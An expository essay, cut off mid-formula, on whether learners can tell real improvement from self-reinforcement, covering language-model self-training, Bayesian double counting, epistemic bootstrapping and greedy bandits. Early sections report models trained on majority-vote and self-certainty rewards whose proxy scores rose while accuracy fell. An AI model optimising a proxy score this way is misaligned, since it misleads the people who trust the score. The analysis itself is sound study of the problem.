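# Refinement and reinforcement in learning systems: can a learner tell improvement from repetition?

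## What counts as improvement, and what only looks like it

A learner is any system that changes its beliefs or behaviour in response to data, such as a person, an algorithm or a trained language model. Learners usually have some measure of their progress, such as a student's confidence in the material or the score an engineer tracks during training. That measure can rise because the learner has come closer to the truth, or to whatever it was aiming at, or because it has grown more attached to what it already thought. These can look much the same to the learner, and the question is when it can tell them apart.

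Language models that train on their own answers show the problem in numbers. Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026), in *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, had Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, answer 3,000 trivia questions. They trained it on the answers it had just given, right or wrong, and repeated the cycle five times. On 600 separate multiple-choice questions, accuracy went from 57.3% to 56.7%, which is to say nowhere. Confidence, meaning the probability that the model puts on its chosen option, kept rising. The researchers had first rescaled it to match accuracy roughly, and by the end it stood about five percentage points too high. The model's answers also became more uniform: their entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability as it writes, fell by 60%. Meanwhile, among the fifth of questions on which the model was most confident, accuracy dropped from 86.7% to 80%. Anyone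 watching confidence and consistency would have seen steady progress. (This is one small model, with three training runs and modest effects.)

A score that the learner gives itself can mislead in the same way. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), one training reward used a majority vote. The model answered a question many times, the most common answer was treated as correct, and each attempt that matched it earned a reward. Another reward, self-certainty, rewarded the model for being confident. When Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct trained on mathematics problems, both rewards rose while performance fell.

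In people, too, some kinds of experience raise confidence without raising accuracy, according to the psychology paper *Overconfidence over the lifespan*. Experts predict better than novices, but they also state their predictions more precisely, so the two groups are often similarly overconfident. Plenty of practice with immediate, unambiguous feedback does reduce overconfidence, but people rarely get it.

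### Policies, scores and distances

A learner's policy is the rule it uses to pick actions or answers, usually a probability distribution. For a language model answering a question, the policy is the set of probabilities it gives to each possible answer.

The target score is the quality one wants, and the proxy score is the measurable stand-in that the learner optimises. In the majority-vote experiment, the target was correct answers and the proxy was agreement with the majority of the model's own attempts. Reward models, which predict how good people would judge an output to be, are also proxies. The same score can be a target or a proxy, depending on the goal. Accuracy on 600 multiple-choice questions is the target when the model's confidence stands in for it, but it is a proxy when the goal is to measure what the model knows about the world.

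KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. For an old policy $Q$ and a new policy $P$ it is

$$D(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x)\,\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

The sum runs over the possible answers $x$. It is zero when the policy hasn't changed, and it grows as the new policy puts weight on answers to which the old one gave little. Suppose a model splits its probability evenly between two answers, and training raises the probability of one of them to 90%. The divergence is $0.9\ln 1.8 + 0.1\ln 0.2$, or about 0.37, whether that answer is right or wrong. A large KL divergence therefore shows only that training changed the policy a lot. The self-certainty reward doesn't measure correctness either. It is an average KL divergence between a uniform distribution over the vocabulary and the model's distribution for the next word, so a model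 can raise it by becoming more certain of any answer, including a wrong one.

### Refinement and reinforcement

Refinement here means a change that brings the learner closer to the truth or to its goal. Reinforcement means strengthening what the learner already believed or did, whether or not it was right. These are working definitions, not established terms.

Refinement and reinforcement can happen together. Someone who half-believes a true thing and comes to believe it firmly has undergone both. Reinforcement does no harm where the learner was already right, and much useful practice consists of it. The worry is reinforcement without refinement, which can make a learner more confident and more consistent with itself, just as refinement can.

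Reinforcement in this sense is also different from reinforcement learning, the training method that makes a policy more likely to produce whatever earned a reward. Reinforcement learning can lead to either refinement or reinforcement, even when the learner generates its own reward, as it does with majority voting. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) explains that on any one problem, the vote converges on the answer the model gives most often, which may be wrong. Training on the vote can therefore entrench mistakes, and it went badly for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. But the same paper cites a run in which this kind of training raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 66.4% to 85.2% on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, with a problem counted as solved when the majority of 64 attempts is correct.

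### What a record of progress is worth

Bayes' rule gives the link between a piece of evidence and a conclusion, and it is easiest to use in odds. The odds of a hypothesis are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 75% is odds of 3 to 1. In the form that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) calls the odds ratio rule, for a hypothesis $H$ and evidence $E$,

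$$\frac{P(H \mid E)}{P(\text{not } H \mid E)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid \text{not } H)}$$

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. For a positive result on a medical test, it is the true positive rate divided by the false positive rate. A test that comes back positive for 90% of sick people and 30% of healthy people has a ratio of 3. A test that comes back positive for everybody catches every case of the disease, but its ratio is 1, so a positive result doesn't help tell who is sick.

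If $H$ is "the learner has improved" and $E$ is its record of progress, then the record is evidence of refinement only to the extent that it would have looked different without any refinement. This is the working test for everything that follows.

As an invented example, suppose that one training run in five improves a model, and that confidence rises in 95% of the runs that improve it and 90% of the runs that don't. Observing a rise in confidence then increases the probability that the model improved from 20% to only 21%. If accuracy on fresh questions rises noticeably in 80% of the good runs and 5% of the others, observing that rise increases the probability from 20% to 80%. Confidence rises in more of the good runs than accuracy does, but it is weaker evidence of improvement because it rises almost as often in the other runs.

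A narrower gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy can also look like improvement without being one. Before any self-training, the model in the experiment by Sumit and colleagues had a mean confidence of 96.3% and an accuracy of 57.3%. Almost anything that lowers the confidence of a model this overconfident shrinks the gap, whether or not its confidence has become a better guide to its accuracy. When half of the model's own answers were replaced with reference answers from the dataset, the raw gap narrowed by about seven percentage points over five rounds. But measured from the rescaled starting point, the same model ended 19 points less confident than its accuracy warranted.

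Recognizing improvement requires knowing what the results would look like if nothing had improved. A majority answer can change from wrong to right by luck, since a new batch of samples may produce a different majority. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* therefore compares majority-vote training with plain resampling. On problems outside the training set that started with a wrong majority answer, the majority became correct about three times as often after training as it did with resampling alone.

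### Evidence counted twice

The simplest way to create the appearance of progress is to count the same evidence more than once. Someone starts with even odds on a claim, 1 to 1, and reads a report with a likelihood ratio of 3. The odds become 3 to 1, a probability of 75%. If the reader rereads the report and counts it as new evidence, the odds become 9 to 1, a probability of 90%, even though the reader has learned nothing new. Five readings counted this way give 243 to 1, or 99.6%, whether or not the report is true.

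The error comes from misapplying Bayes' rule. Likelihood ratios can be multiplied in the simple way used above only when the pieces of evidence are probabilistically independent given whichever hypothesis is true, a condition stated in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic*. The ratio for the second reading should compare how probable the words are under each hypothesis, *given that the reader has already seen them*. They are certain whether the claim is true or false, so the ratio is 1 and the odds should stay at 3 to 1. A second report from an equally reliable person who had investigated separately would have justified 9 to 1.

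Most real cases lie somewhere between copying and independence. Suppose a newspaper reports a claim 75% of the time when it is true and 25% of the time when it is false, which gives a likelihood ratio of 3. A second newspaper is equally likely to copy the first or to make its own enquiries with the same reliability. If it agrees, its ratio is 0.875 over 0.625, or 1.4, and the odds that the claim is true rise from 3 to 1 to 4.2 to 1, or about 81%. The value of the agreement depends on how the second paper got its story, which readers may not be able to tell from the printed words alone.

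Counting the same report twice often brings a reader closer to the truth by luck. Of the claims that such a report supports from even odds, three in four are true, and the extra confidence helps on those. On the rest, it takes the reader much further from the truth. The Brier score is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for true, 0 for false), so lower is better. It averages 0.1875 for a reader who stops at 75% and 0.21 for one who goes on to 90%, so the second reading made things worse overall, even though it helped in most cases.

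In section 265 of *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein describes a man who is unsure whether he has remembered a train's departure time correctly and checks by picturing the page of the timetable. Wittgenstein objects that the remembered page could confirm the time only if it could itself be tested. Otherwise, the man is like someone who buys several copies of the morning paper to make sure that the news in it is true. "Justification", Wittgenstein writes, "consists in appealing to something independent." The remark is part of his argument against the possibility of a private language, one that only its speaker could understand. Every reading of that argument is controversial, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Private Language*, but the point about newspapers doesn't depend on the rest of the argument.

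A second copy of the paper does, however, check whether the first had a misprint. Similarly, asking a language model a question 64 times gives good evidence about which answer the model is most likely to give, and much weaker evidence about whether that answer is correct. Consistency rules out a slip in a single attempt, but people can easily assume it rules out other errors too.

Something close to double counting also turns up inside the self-training loop. If a model trains on exact samples from its own distribution $p_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable parameters, the expected update is zero:

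$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y)\big] = \nabla_\theta \sum_y p_\theta(y) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

Training on a sampled answer pulls the model towards that answer, but these pulls cancel when averaged over all the answers the model might have given, so self-training does not inherently make a model surer. Sumit and colleagues traced most of the increase in certainty to their standard loop fitting each answer twice, which pulled the model towards the one answer it happened to have given. The rest came from the sampling method, which cut off the less likely continuations. The standard loop kept 79.5% of the model's entropy per round. This rose to 85.6% when they only restored the full range of continuations, and to 94.4% when they only switched to fitting each answer once. Less training explains only part of the second gain, because a control with half the answers,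 each seen twice, and the same number of training steps kept 88.1%. With both changes, the entropy stayed flat, but the researchers ran that version only once, and it ended up underconfident on the multiple-choice questions.

The parallel with the newspaper is loose, since training by gradients is not Bayesian updating. The model's case is also a little worse than the newspaper reader's, because a reader learns something from a report the first time, while an answer drawn from the model's own probabilities gives it no new information about the world even the first time.

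### How assumptions get into the evidence

Double counting is easy to correct once someone points it out. Harder problems come from the denominator of the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing this record if nothing had improved. The learner often estimates that probability from the very beliefs in question. It may check a source's reliability using only that source. It may choose its own data, and so never collect the observation that would have shown it was wrong. It may interpret the data through a fixed assumption, and so treat contrary results as noise or as evidence about something else. It may label the data itself, as in the majority vote, where the model's most common answer is taken as correct. Or it may optimise a learned score, in which case it is rewarded for exploiting the score's errors. A learner can do several of these at once while applying Bayes' rule correctly.

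## Can a source of belief vouch for its own reliability?

In *Reliabilism Leveled* (2000), the philosopher Jonathan Vogel introduced Roxanne, whose car has a working fuel gauge. She has never checked the gauge and has no reason to think that it works or that it doesn't. One day it reads "full", so she believes the tank is full. She then notes that the reading matches the contents of the tank, so the gauge was right this time. After repeating this daily for some weeks, she has a long list of correct readings and no errors, and she concludes that the gauge is reliable. Her procedure is now called bootstrapping.

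Roxanne never looked into the tank. Every entry on her list compares the gauge with a belief she got from the gauge. Hardly anyone thinks this is a way to find out whether a gauge works, but philosophers disagree about where she goes wrong, because each step of her reasoning looks harmless.

### Harmless steps, absurd conclusion

Vogel meant the case as an objection to reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if and only if a reliable process formed it. Titelbaum sets out the reasoning in *Tell Me You Love Me*. Roxanne's eyesight is reliable, so her belief about where the needle points is justified. The gauge is reliable too, so her belief about the tank is justified. From these two beliefs she can deduce that the reading matches the tank, and from many matches she can infer by ordinary induction that the gauge is reliable. A reliabilist seems committed to calling this conclusion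 justified. Titelbaum adds that nobody in the literature holds the theory in quite this bare form, but the usual refinement doesn't help. On that refinement, a belief isn't justified if the person has evidence against it. Roxanne started with no evidence that her gauge was reliable, but she has no evidence against it either.

The problem arises even without induction, as Titelbaum's version shows. Suppose Roxanne knows that the gauge is either reliable or "anti-reliable", meaning that it never matches the tank. After a single look, she concludes that the gauge matches the tank this time. She can then deduce that it is reliable, so the problem is not the size of her sample.

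Stewart Cohen argued in 2002 that the trouble extends beyond reliabilism to any theory that allows "basic knowledge", which is knowledge from a source that the person doesn't yet know to be reliable. Such theories make some things too easy to know, and Cohen called this the problem of easy knowledge. Bootstrapping is one form of it. The other form needs only a deduction. Someone who sees a red table can infer that it isn't a white table under a red lamp, without checking the lighting. That inference relies on closure, the principle that a person who has justification for some premises also has it for whatever they entail.

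Cohen (2010), in *Bootstrapping, Defeasible Reasoning, and A Priori Justification*, replaces the gauge with colour vision. A man who has no idea whether his colour vision is reliable tests it by looking at coloured cards. The first card looks red, so he believes that it is red and concludes that his colour vision worked. He does the same with more cards and gets a perfect score, but he would have got one even if red things always looked green to him.

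### Where the support goes missing

Roxanne takes each belief about the tank from the gauge, so the two always agree, whether the gauge is sound or stuck. A hundred matches have a probability of 1 in both cases, so the likelihood ratio is 1. Her record of matches should not change her odds that the gauge is reliable.

(The readings themselves might give her a clue. A needle that stayed on "full" through a month of driving would give a stuck gauge away. But she would be relying on her knowledge that driving uses up fuel, which she didn't get from the gauge.)

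Now give her a dipstick. Suppose it agrees with the gauge 95% of the time if the gauge is sound and 50% of the time if it isn't. One agreement has a likelihood ratio of 0.95 over 0.5, or 1.9. Ten agreements, on different days and with different amounts of fuel in the tank, give

$$\left(\frac{0.95}{0.5}\right)^{10} \approx 613$$

If she began with even odds, the odds that the gauge is sound are now 613 to 1. One disagreement would have divided her odds by ten, because a sound gauge disagrees 5% of the time and a faulty one 50%. Checking on different days also matters, because ten dips in one afternoon, without driving, would mostly repeat the same evidence.

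The same figures show how bootstrapping goes wrong. Treat the dipstick as exact, and suppose that Roxanne starts at 50%. Before any check, the probability that today's reading is right is 72.5%, halfway between 95% and 50%. If she dips the tank and finds the reading right, her probability that the gauge is sound should rise to 65.5%. If she finds it wrong, it should fall to 9.1%. If she only looks at the gauge, she has found out neither, and she has to average the two:

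$$0.725 \times 0.655 + 0.275 \times 0.091 = 0.5$$

Roxanne's confidence ends where it began. Bootstrapping instead treats the 72.5% chance that the reading is right as 100%, as if she had observed that it was right, and raises her confidence to 65.5%. After ten rounds, her odds are 613 to 1, the same as ten real checks would have given her.

### Rules against feedback

Jonathan Weisberg proposed a rule to stop this, the No Feedback principle, in *Bootstrapping in General* (2010). In Cohen's simplified wording, it applies when someone infers an intermediate claim from some premises, and then a conclusion from that claim. If the premises don't support the conclusion by themselves, the intermediate claim can't be used to reach it. Roxanne's premises are the gauge's readings on Monday and Tuesday. Those readings alone are no evidence that the gauge is reliable, so she can't use "the tank was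 full on Monday" to reach that conclusion.

Weisberg thought that such a rule was needed even for sources people already have reason to trust. In his example, Starla knows that the *Times* is reliable. She reads the first sentence, believes it, counts it as a success for the paper, and becomes very slightly more confident about the next sentence, though she isn't entitled even to this slight increase. Cohen agrees, but he thinks this can be explained without a new principle. Starla already expected the first sentence to be true because she knew the paper was reliable. When she read it, she learned what it said but got no further evidence that it was true.

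Cohen's main objection is that No Feedback forbids too much. A card's looking red is no evidence that its apparent colour matches its real one, so the principle stops the man with the cards from concluding that the colours match. But it still lets him believe that the card looks red and is red. That belief plainly entails that the colours match, so closure would fail in an especially awkward case.

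The objection is much weaker once beliefs come in degrees. When the gauge reads "full", the probability that the tank is full is 72.5%, and so is the probability that the reading is right. Roxanne can infer either claim from the other. The only reason the reading doesn't support the claim that it matches the tank is that this claim was already at 72.5% before she looked. But she can't use the match to raise her confidence in the gauge. This answer requires her to have some probability that the gauge is sound before she reads it, and defenders of basic knowledge deny that she needs any prior view of the gauge.

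Vogel himself suggested a different solution, a ban on using a rule of inference to establish its own reliability. Cohen replies by imagining an oracle that tells the man with the cards that if his colour vision ever works some number of times in a row, it is reliable. The man can then deduce from his perfect score that his colour vision is reliable. Closure fails again if the ban covers deductions, and the absurd result returns if it covers only induction. Cohen also points out that the ban, as Vogel words it, rules out even the first step from "looks red" to "is red", because the belief that a card is red also supports the conclusion, so the ban would destroy the basic knowledge it was meant to protect.

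Douven and Kelp, in *Proper bootstrapping*, call Weisberg's blanket rejection of bootstrapping unwarranted and unwelcome, and draw on an older discussion in the philosophy of science to argue for more modest restrictions. Scientists use a theory to interpret the measurements that test it, and this can be respectable if the measurements could still have contradicted the theory.

### Tests that a false claim would fail

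That possibility of a bad result is central to Titelbaum's diagnosis. He objects to what he calls a no-lose investigation, in which the investigator doesn't yet have justification for a claim. She knows in advance that her inquiry won't give her justification for the opposite, and that if the claim is true, she will end up with justification for it.

In his illustration, a king has heard an unreliable rumour that a visiting jester is a ladies' man. The king orders the jester, on pain of death, to tell the court about his conquests, with true stories if the rumour is true and convincing inventions if it is false. The jester is in fact a ladies' man and every story he tells is true, but the king has still learned nothing about the rumour, because he ordered stories that would support it whether or not it was true.

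Vogel had anticipated a similar complaint and gave a counterexample. The process by which people come to believe that they are conscious could never produce the answer "no", yet it is surely reliable. Titelbaum answers that this inquiry lacks the first mark, since no one ever wonders whether she is conscious without already having justification for thinking that she is. That seems right, and the averaging above also supports him, because if one possible result of an inquiry would raise a probability, another possible result has to lower it.

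The philosopher Deborah Mayo has built a theory of statistics around a similar requirement, which she calls severity. According to *Error Statistics versus Bayes Factor Tests* (Mayo, 2025), a claim passes a severe test when the test would probably have found it false, or flawed in a specific way, if and only if it is. The severity of the test is that probability. Mayo (2024) holds that there is no evidence for a claim when little or nothing has been done that would have exposed a flaw in it.

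Roxanne's test has no severity, since it had no chance of exposing a bad gauge. Suppose instead that she checks the gauge against the dipstick ten times and passes it only if the two agree every time. A faulty gauge would fail that test 99.9% of the time. But a sound one would fail it 40% of the time, so the test isn't very good at failing only faulty gauges. If she allows one disagreement, a faulty gauge still fails about 99% of the time and a sound one only 9%.

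Severity and the likelihood ratio give the same verdict on Roxanne, but they are different ideas. *Severe Testing* (Mayo, 2019) distinguishes the goal of well-tested claims from the goal of probable ones. If Roxanne's car had come from a factory where nearly all gauges work, her gauge would very probably be sound, but her own testing would have contributed nothing to that probability. Severity also depends on the whole procedure, not just the reported result. A researcher who tries twenty useless treatments, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, has a 64% chance of at least one apparent success. If the researcher publishes only that success, it looks like a single test that a useless treatment would probably have failed. A Bayesian can also account for the selection, but only by knowing about the other nineteen trials and including them in the calculation.

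### When there is no dipstick

A driver can always check a gauge with a dipstick, but it is less clear what could serve as an independent check on eyesight, memory or reasoning. Cohen sets out the difficulty as two plausible claims. The first is that people can't trust their senses until they have reason to think them reliable. The second is that they can't have such a reason without first using their senses. If both claims are true, nobody could ever begin to trust their senses.

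Alston (1986), in *Epistemic Circularity*, examines the track-record argument, the most direct argument for the reliability of the senses. Someone collects a large sample of perceptual beliefs, finds that 97% of them were true, and concludes that perception is reliable. The argument isn't logically circular, because the conclusion isn't among the premises. But checking the beliefs requires perception, whether one looks again, asks someone else to look, or examines a photograph. Alston calls the argument epistemically circular because anyone who accepts its premises already relies on its conclusion in practice. Less direct arguments have the same problem. For instance, one could argue that the senses are reliable because they allow successful prediction, but people use their senses to find out whether a prediction succeeded.

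Alston claims that such an argument can still justify its conclusion. He supposes that if a person believes something because it appears so to her senses, and she has no strong reason to doubt it, her belief is justified. She doesn't also need justification for believing that her senses are reliable. If he is right, her premises can be justified before her conclusion is, and the argument can then justify the conclusion. Alston defends the supposition with a regress argument. If a perceptual belief needs support from a further belief in reliability, that further belief presumably needs support of its own, and so on without end. At some point a condition has to be enough by itself, and he asks why that can't be the first one.

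Alston acknowledges that the argument can't rationally persuade anyone who truly doubts the senses. He also acknowledges that it can't satisfy someone who wants to show that every premise she uses is justified, because she will soon need the reliability of perception as a premise, which makes the argument circular in the ordinary sense. *Why Worry about Epistemic Circularity?* adds further limits and concludes that Alston's position has more serious drawbacks than he realised. Melchior (2024), in *Bootstrapping and Persuasive Argumentation*, explains the failure to persuade in terms of what it is rational for a person to believe given her other beliefs, and leaves aside whether justification passes from premises to conclusion.

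The failure to persuade is serious for a learner who wants to know whether a source is reliable. A believer in horoscopes could check each horoscope against another and compile an excellent record. On Alston's account, perception differs because it is in fact reliable. That may affect what the believer in horoscopes and someone who trusts perception are each justified in believing, but neither can discover the difference from the track record, since both records look the same.

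James Van Cleve takes the opposing view in *Is Knowledge Easy—or Impossible?* (2003). As Titelbaum reports his argument, any theory strict enough to rule out bootstrapping also leads to scepticism, so we may have to permit some bootstrapping if we are to know anything. Altschul (2012), in *Entitlement, Justification, and the Bootstrapping Problem*, similarly objects that those who deny basic knowledge over-intellectualise knowledge. A small child can know that there is milk in her cup without having considered whether her eyes work.

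They are right that trust has to begin somewhere, before there is evidence for it, but it doesn't follow that a source's agreement with itself should *increase* that trust. Someone can start out 99% confident that her eyes are reliable, form beliefs about the world on that basis, and remain at 99% after a thousand checks of her eyes against themselves. She avoids scepticism without bootstrapping. As Titelbaum describes it, the philosopher Crispin Wright's position is comparable. Wright thinks that people are entitled to accept the reliability of a few fundamental processes, such as perception, without evidence, but that they need evidence to trust a fuel gauge.

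Van Cleve's side can fairly reply that this states the starting point without defending it, since a believer in horoscopes may also start at 99%. Wright's restriction to fundamental processes excludes horoscopes, but the special treatment of those processes still needs a justification, and no track record can provide one without the same circularity. There may be no answer to scepticism about perception as a whole that would persuade a sceptic. Most practical questions about reliability are narrower, and for those there is usually something else to check against.

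### Agreement and shared errors

Alston says that having a second person look at the scene "hardly changes the logic of the situation", because that person relies on the senses too. This is true if the doubt is about sense perception in general, but a second person is an excellent check on one man's colour vision. If red things look green to him, a friend with normal sight will expose the error by naming the colours of the cards aloud, whereas a friend with the same defect will agree with him on every card. Whether a check is independent therefore depends on which error one is worried about, and a check that shares the error is little help in finding it.

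Three judges who answer yes-or-no questions show the difference in numbers. Each is right 60% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is right when all three are right or when exactly two are:

$$0.6^3 + 3 \times 0.6^2 \times 0.4 = 0.648$$

If three judges are each right 60% of the time and err independently, the majority is right 64.8% of the time. If they always err together, the majority is right 60% of the time, and the second and third judges add nothing. With 101 judges, the majority is right about 98% of the time if they err independently, but still 60% if they always err together.

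How often judges agree is also a misleading sign of their quality. The three independent judges all agree on only 28% of questions, but when they do, they are right 77% of the time. The judges who err together agree on every question and are right 60% of the time. An observer who saw only how often each panel agreed might well prefer the worse one. Many answers sampled from one language model can resemble the panel that errs together, since the same flaw in the model can affect them all.

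Pooling the verdicts of independent judges makes accuracy worse if the judges are bad. When three independent judges are each right only 40% of the time, their majority is right 35.2% of the time. Independence also isn't the best possible arrangement. Three independent judges who are each right 60% of the time produce a correct majority 64.8% of the time, but the majority can do better if they tend to make their mistakes on different questions, because two correct judges will often outvote the one who is wrong.

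In practice people seldom know whether two sources share their errors, and even a modest suspicion can be expensive. Suppose that Roxanne's worry is a gauge that reads too high, and that there is a one-in-five chance that a previous owner marked the dipstick by copying the gauge. A copied dipstick would agree with the gauge 95% of the time whether the gauge was sound or not. If $c$ is the chance of copying, and copying is equally likely for sound and faulty gauges, then $n$ agreements have a likelihood ratio of

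$$\frac{0.95^n}{c \times 0.95^n + (1-c) \times 0.5^n}$$

With no chance of copying, ten agreements gave a ratio of 613. The ratio falls to about 86 if the chance is one in a hundred, and to about 5 if it is one in five. More agreements hardly help, because the ratio can never rise above $1/c$, where $c$ is the chance of copying. If that chance is one in five, Roxanne could start from even odds, dip the tank every day for a year, and never get past 5 to 1. She would do better to find out who marked the dipstick, or to fill the empty tank from a can of known size and check the gauge.

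## Choosing which data to collect: how a learner avoids finding out it is wrong

Roxanne went wrong because she never looked in the tank. A learner that measures accurately can make a similar mistake if it also chooses what to measure. Someone who hates her first oyster and never orders another won't find out if she is wrong about oysters, because her other meals give her no evidence about them.

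The standard model of this situation is the bandit problem, named after the one-armed bandit, a type of slot machine. A learner repeatedly picks one of several options and sees only that option's result. Exploitation is picking the option that looks best so far, and exploration is picking a different one to learn more about it. The learner has to trade one off against the other because exploration usually gives a worse result now, while any benefit comes later.

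### One unlucky start

Suppose that option A succeeds 60% of the time and option B 50%. The learner doesn't know this. It tries each option once and is greedy from then on, which means that it always takes the option with the best average so far and never explores on purpose. If A fails on its only trial and B succeeds, A has an average of 0 and B has an average of 1. Later failures will bring B's average down, but never to 0, because it includes that first success. The learner therefore never tries A again. The probability of this start is

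$$0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.20$$

One learner in five permanently drops the better option after a single trial. In another 20% of cases, both options fail at first, and the learner picks at random until one succeeds, then stays with that one. In five out of eleven of these cases it settles on B, the worse option, which adds nine percentage points to the risk.

After 1,000 further trials of B, the learner knows B's success rate with a standard error of only

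$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{1000}} \approx 0.016$$

The learner's forecasts for the next trial are accurate, and it is right to be confident in them. But its estimate of A still rests on one failure. The results from B are equally likely whether A succeeds 60% of the time or 10%, so their likelihood ratio between those two hypotheses is 1, and another million trials of B wouldn't change that. The learner has refined its estimate of B and reinforced its choice of B without getting any new evidence about A.

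Researchers measure such a mistake by its regret, the shortfall compared with always taking the best option. A learner stuck on B loses 0.1 successes per trial on average, so its regret keeps growing by about 100 successes every 1,000 trials.

A longer trial period at the start would help, but it wouldn't remove the problem. *Bandit Social Learning* (Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2023) studies customers who read all the earlier reviews of two products and then buy the one that looks better. No customer has a reason to try the worse-looking product for the benefit of later ones, so together they behave like a greedy learner. The group can provably settle on the worse product even when it starts with many reviews of each. This can happen if the better product's average rating falls below the other's at some point. Customers then switch, and the other product's average may never fall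 far enough to send them back.

### Decoys

Whether a greedy learner can get stuck depends on what it can infer from its results about the options it isn't trying. Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025), in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, worked out exactly when it can get stuck. Their learner starts with a list of possible accounts of the world, each giving an average reward for every option. The true account is on the list. If it weren't, the learner could stay wrong for other reasons, even with ample data. In each round, the learner finds the account that best fits its results so far and takes the option with the highest average reward in that account.

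The danger comes from what the researchers call a decoy. Write $f^*$ for the true account and $a^*$ for the option that is really best. A decoy is another account on the list, $f_{\text{dec}}$, with a different best option $a_{\text{dec}}$, such that

$$f_{\text{dec}}(a_{\text{dec}}) = f^*(a_{\text{dec}}) < f^*(a^*)$$

A decoy recommends a worse option but correctly predicts that option's results, so a learner that follows it gets the results it expected.

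A problem is self-identifiable if knowing the true average of any inferior option is enough to show that the option is inferior. This is the same as having no decoy, because any account that fits an inferior option's true average but makes that option the best would be a decoy.

In the example of A and B, the learner knew nothing that connected the two success rates. The account on which A succeeds 30% of the time and B 50% was therefore a decoy, because it was right about B and recommended B. But suppose the learner knows that the two rates add up to 110%. This rules out the decoy, because any account that is right about B must put A at 60% and rank it first. Even a learner that began by taking B every time would learn that B succeeds half the time and work out that A is better.

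Slivkins and his co-authors proved that this distinction decides the matter, at least for finite lists and normally distributed noise. If there is no decoy, the greedy learner's expected regret after $t$ rounds is at most

$$T_0 + \left(\frac{K}{\Gamma}\right)^2 O(\log t)$$

Here $T_0$ is the number of warm-up trials, $K$ is the number of options, and $\Gamma$ is the smallest gap between the true average of an option and a different average that some other account gives it. The notation $O(\log t)$ means that this part grows no faster than a constant times the logarithm of $t$, which is very slow. If there is a decoy, and the learner starts with one trial of each option, then with some probability $p > 0$ it takes the decoy's option in every later round. Its expected regret is then at least

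$$(t - T_0) \times p \times \big(f^*(a^*) - f^*(a_{\text{dec}})\big)$$

which grows in proportion to time.

The proof that the learner can get stuck combines two events. First, by bad luck, the other options' warm-up results fall close to the decoy's predictions. After that, the average result of the decoy's recommended option stays close to its true value, as averages usually do. The decoy then fits the data better than any other account in every round. The learner therefore keeps taking the option it recommends and never collects new results from the other options to correct the misleading ones from the warm-up.

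If there is no decoy, each trial of an inferior option makes the learner surer of that option's average. Eventually, the only accounts that still fit the data rank another option higher, and the learner switches. This is only weak evidence in favor of greedy learning because, as Slivkins and colleagues point out, almost any sensible method would succeed on such a problem.

The theorem shows that getting stuck is possible, but not that it is likely, because the guaranteed minimum for $p$ shrinks exponentially as the number of options grows or as the gaps between accounts narrow. In the example of A and B, $p$ was at least 20%.

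Decoys are common, even when the learner knows a lot about how its options are related. Suppose a baker can use more or less salt and a hotter or cooler oven, and knows that their effects on a loaf's quality simply add up. More salt actually adds 0.6 points and less salt takes away 0.6, while a hotter oven adds 0.2 and a cooler one takes away 0.2. The best loaf scores 0.8, but the baker has settled on more salt and a cooler oven, which scores 0.4. The score would also be 0.4 in a decoy where more salt added 0.3 and a cooler oven added 0.1, so that the baker already had the best recipe. Slivkins and his co-authors show that nearly every problem of this additive kind has a decoy. The same is true when the learner knows only that similar options give similar results. In that case, the decoy's scores peak at the option already in use and fall gradually as the options become less similar to it.

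In *Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (1993), Drew Fudenberg and David Levine described the same predicament in game theory. In a self-confirming equilibrium, each player correctly predicts the moves the others make, but may be wrong about what they would do in situations that never come up. For example, a firm stays out of a market because it expects the incumbent to start a price war. The incumbent would not actually start one, but the firm never learns this because it never enters.

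A stricter version of the concept assumes that opponents occasionally deviate, so players also learn what happens after those deviations. This wouldn't help the firm, because only its own entry would reveal how the incumbent responds.

### When variety does the exploring

Some learners get the exploration they need without choosing it, because their circumstances keep changing. In a contextual bandit, the learner sees information about the current case before it picks an option. A bookshop's website might see the price and length of several books and choose one to display. Suppose that sales depend on price and length through the same linear formula for every book, and that the books on offer change daily. Even if the shop always displays the book it expects to sell best, it will display books of many prices and lengths. The shop can then estimate both effects from its sales and predict the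 sales of books it has never displayed.

Slivkins and his co-authors prove that there is no decoy in this linear case if the features of each option vary enough, and vary independently of the other options' features. Suppose the results so far have revealed the effect of price but not of length. Sooner or later, there will be a day when every book on offer would provide new information about length, so the shop will learn about length whichever book it picks. This continues until the shop knows every effect.

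Even a small amount of variation is enough in principle, but learning may be slow. Earlier work added random noise of size $\sigma$ to the features and found that the greedy learner's regret after $T$ rounds was at most about $\sqrt{T}/\sigma$, so halving the noise doubles the bound.

The guarantee fails if one option has a feature that the others lack. Suppose one product is always the same audiobook and the rest are printed books. If the shop wrongly believes that its customers dislike audio, it will never display the audiobook, and varying the printed books will not correct the belief. The guarantee also depends on the formula. If the learner can assume only that similar cases have similar results, almost every problem has decoys again, because the learner cannot draw conclusions about options far from those it has tried.

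### What it costs to find out

The simplest way to escape is to choose at random now and then. If the learner stuck on B picks an option at random in 5% of its trials, it tries A about once in every 40. Its average for A soon climbs towards 60%, and it switches. Over 10,000 trials, a learner that already prefers A loses about 25 successes to random choices, because they send it to B about 250 times and B yields 0.1 fewer successes per trial on average. A learner that stays stuck on B loses 1,000. But a learner that explores at a fixed rate keeps losing successes this way long after it has enough evidence.

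A more economical method is optimism under uncertainty, which gives each option credit for what the learner doesn't yet know about it. The algorithm UCB1 adds a bonus to each option's average and takes the option with the highest total:

$$\text{average} + \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln t}{n}}$$

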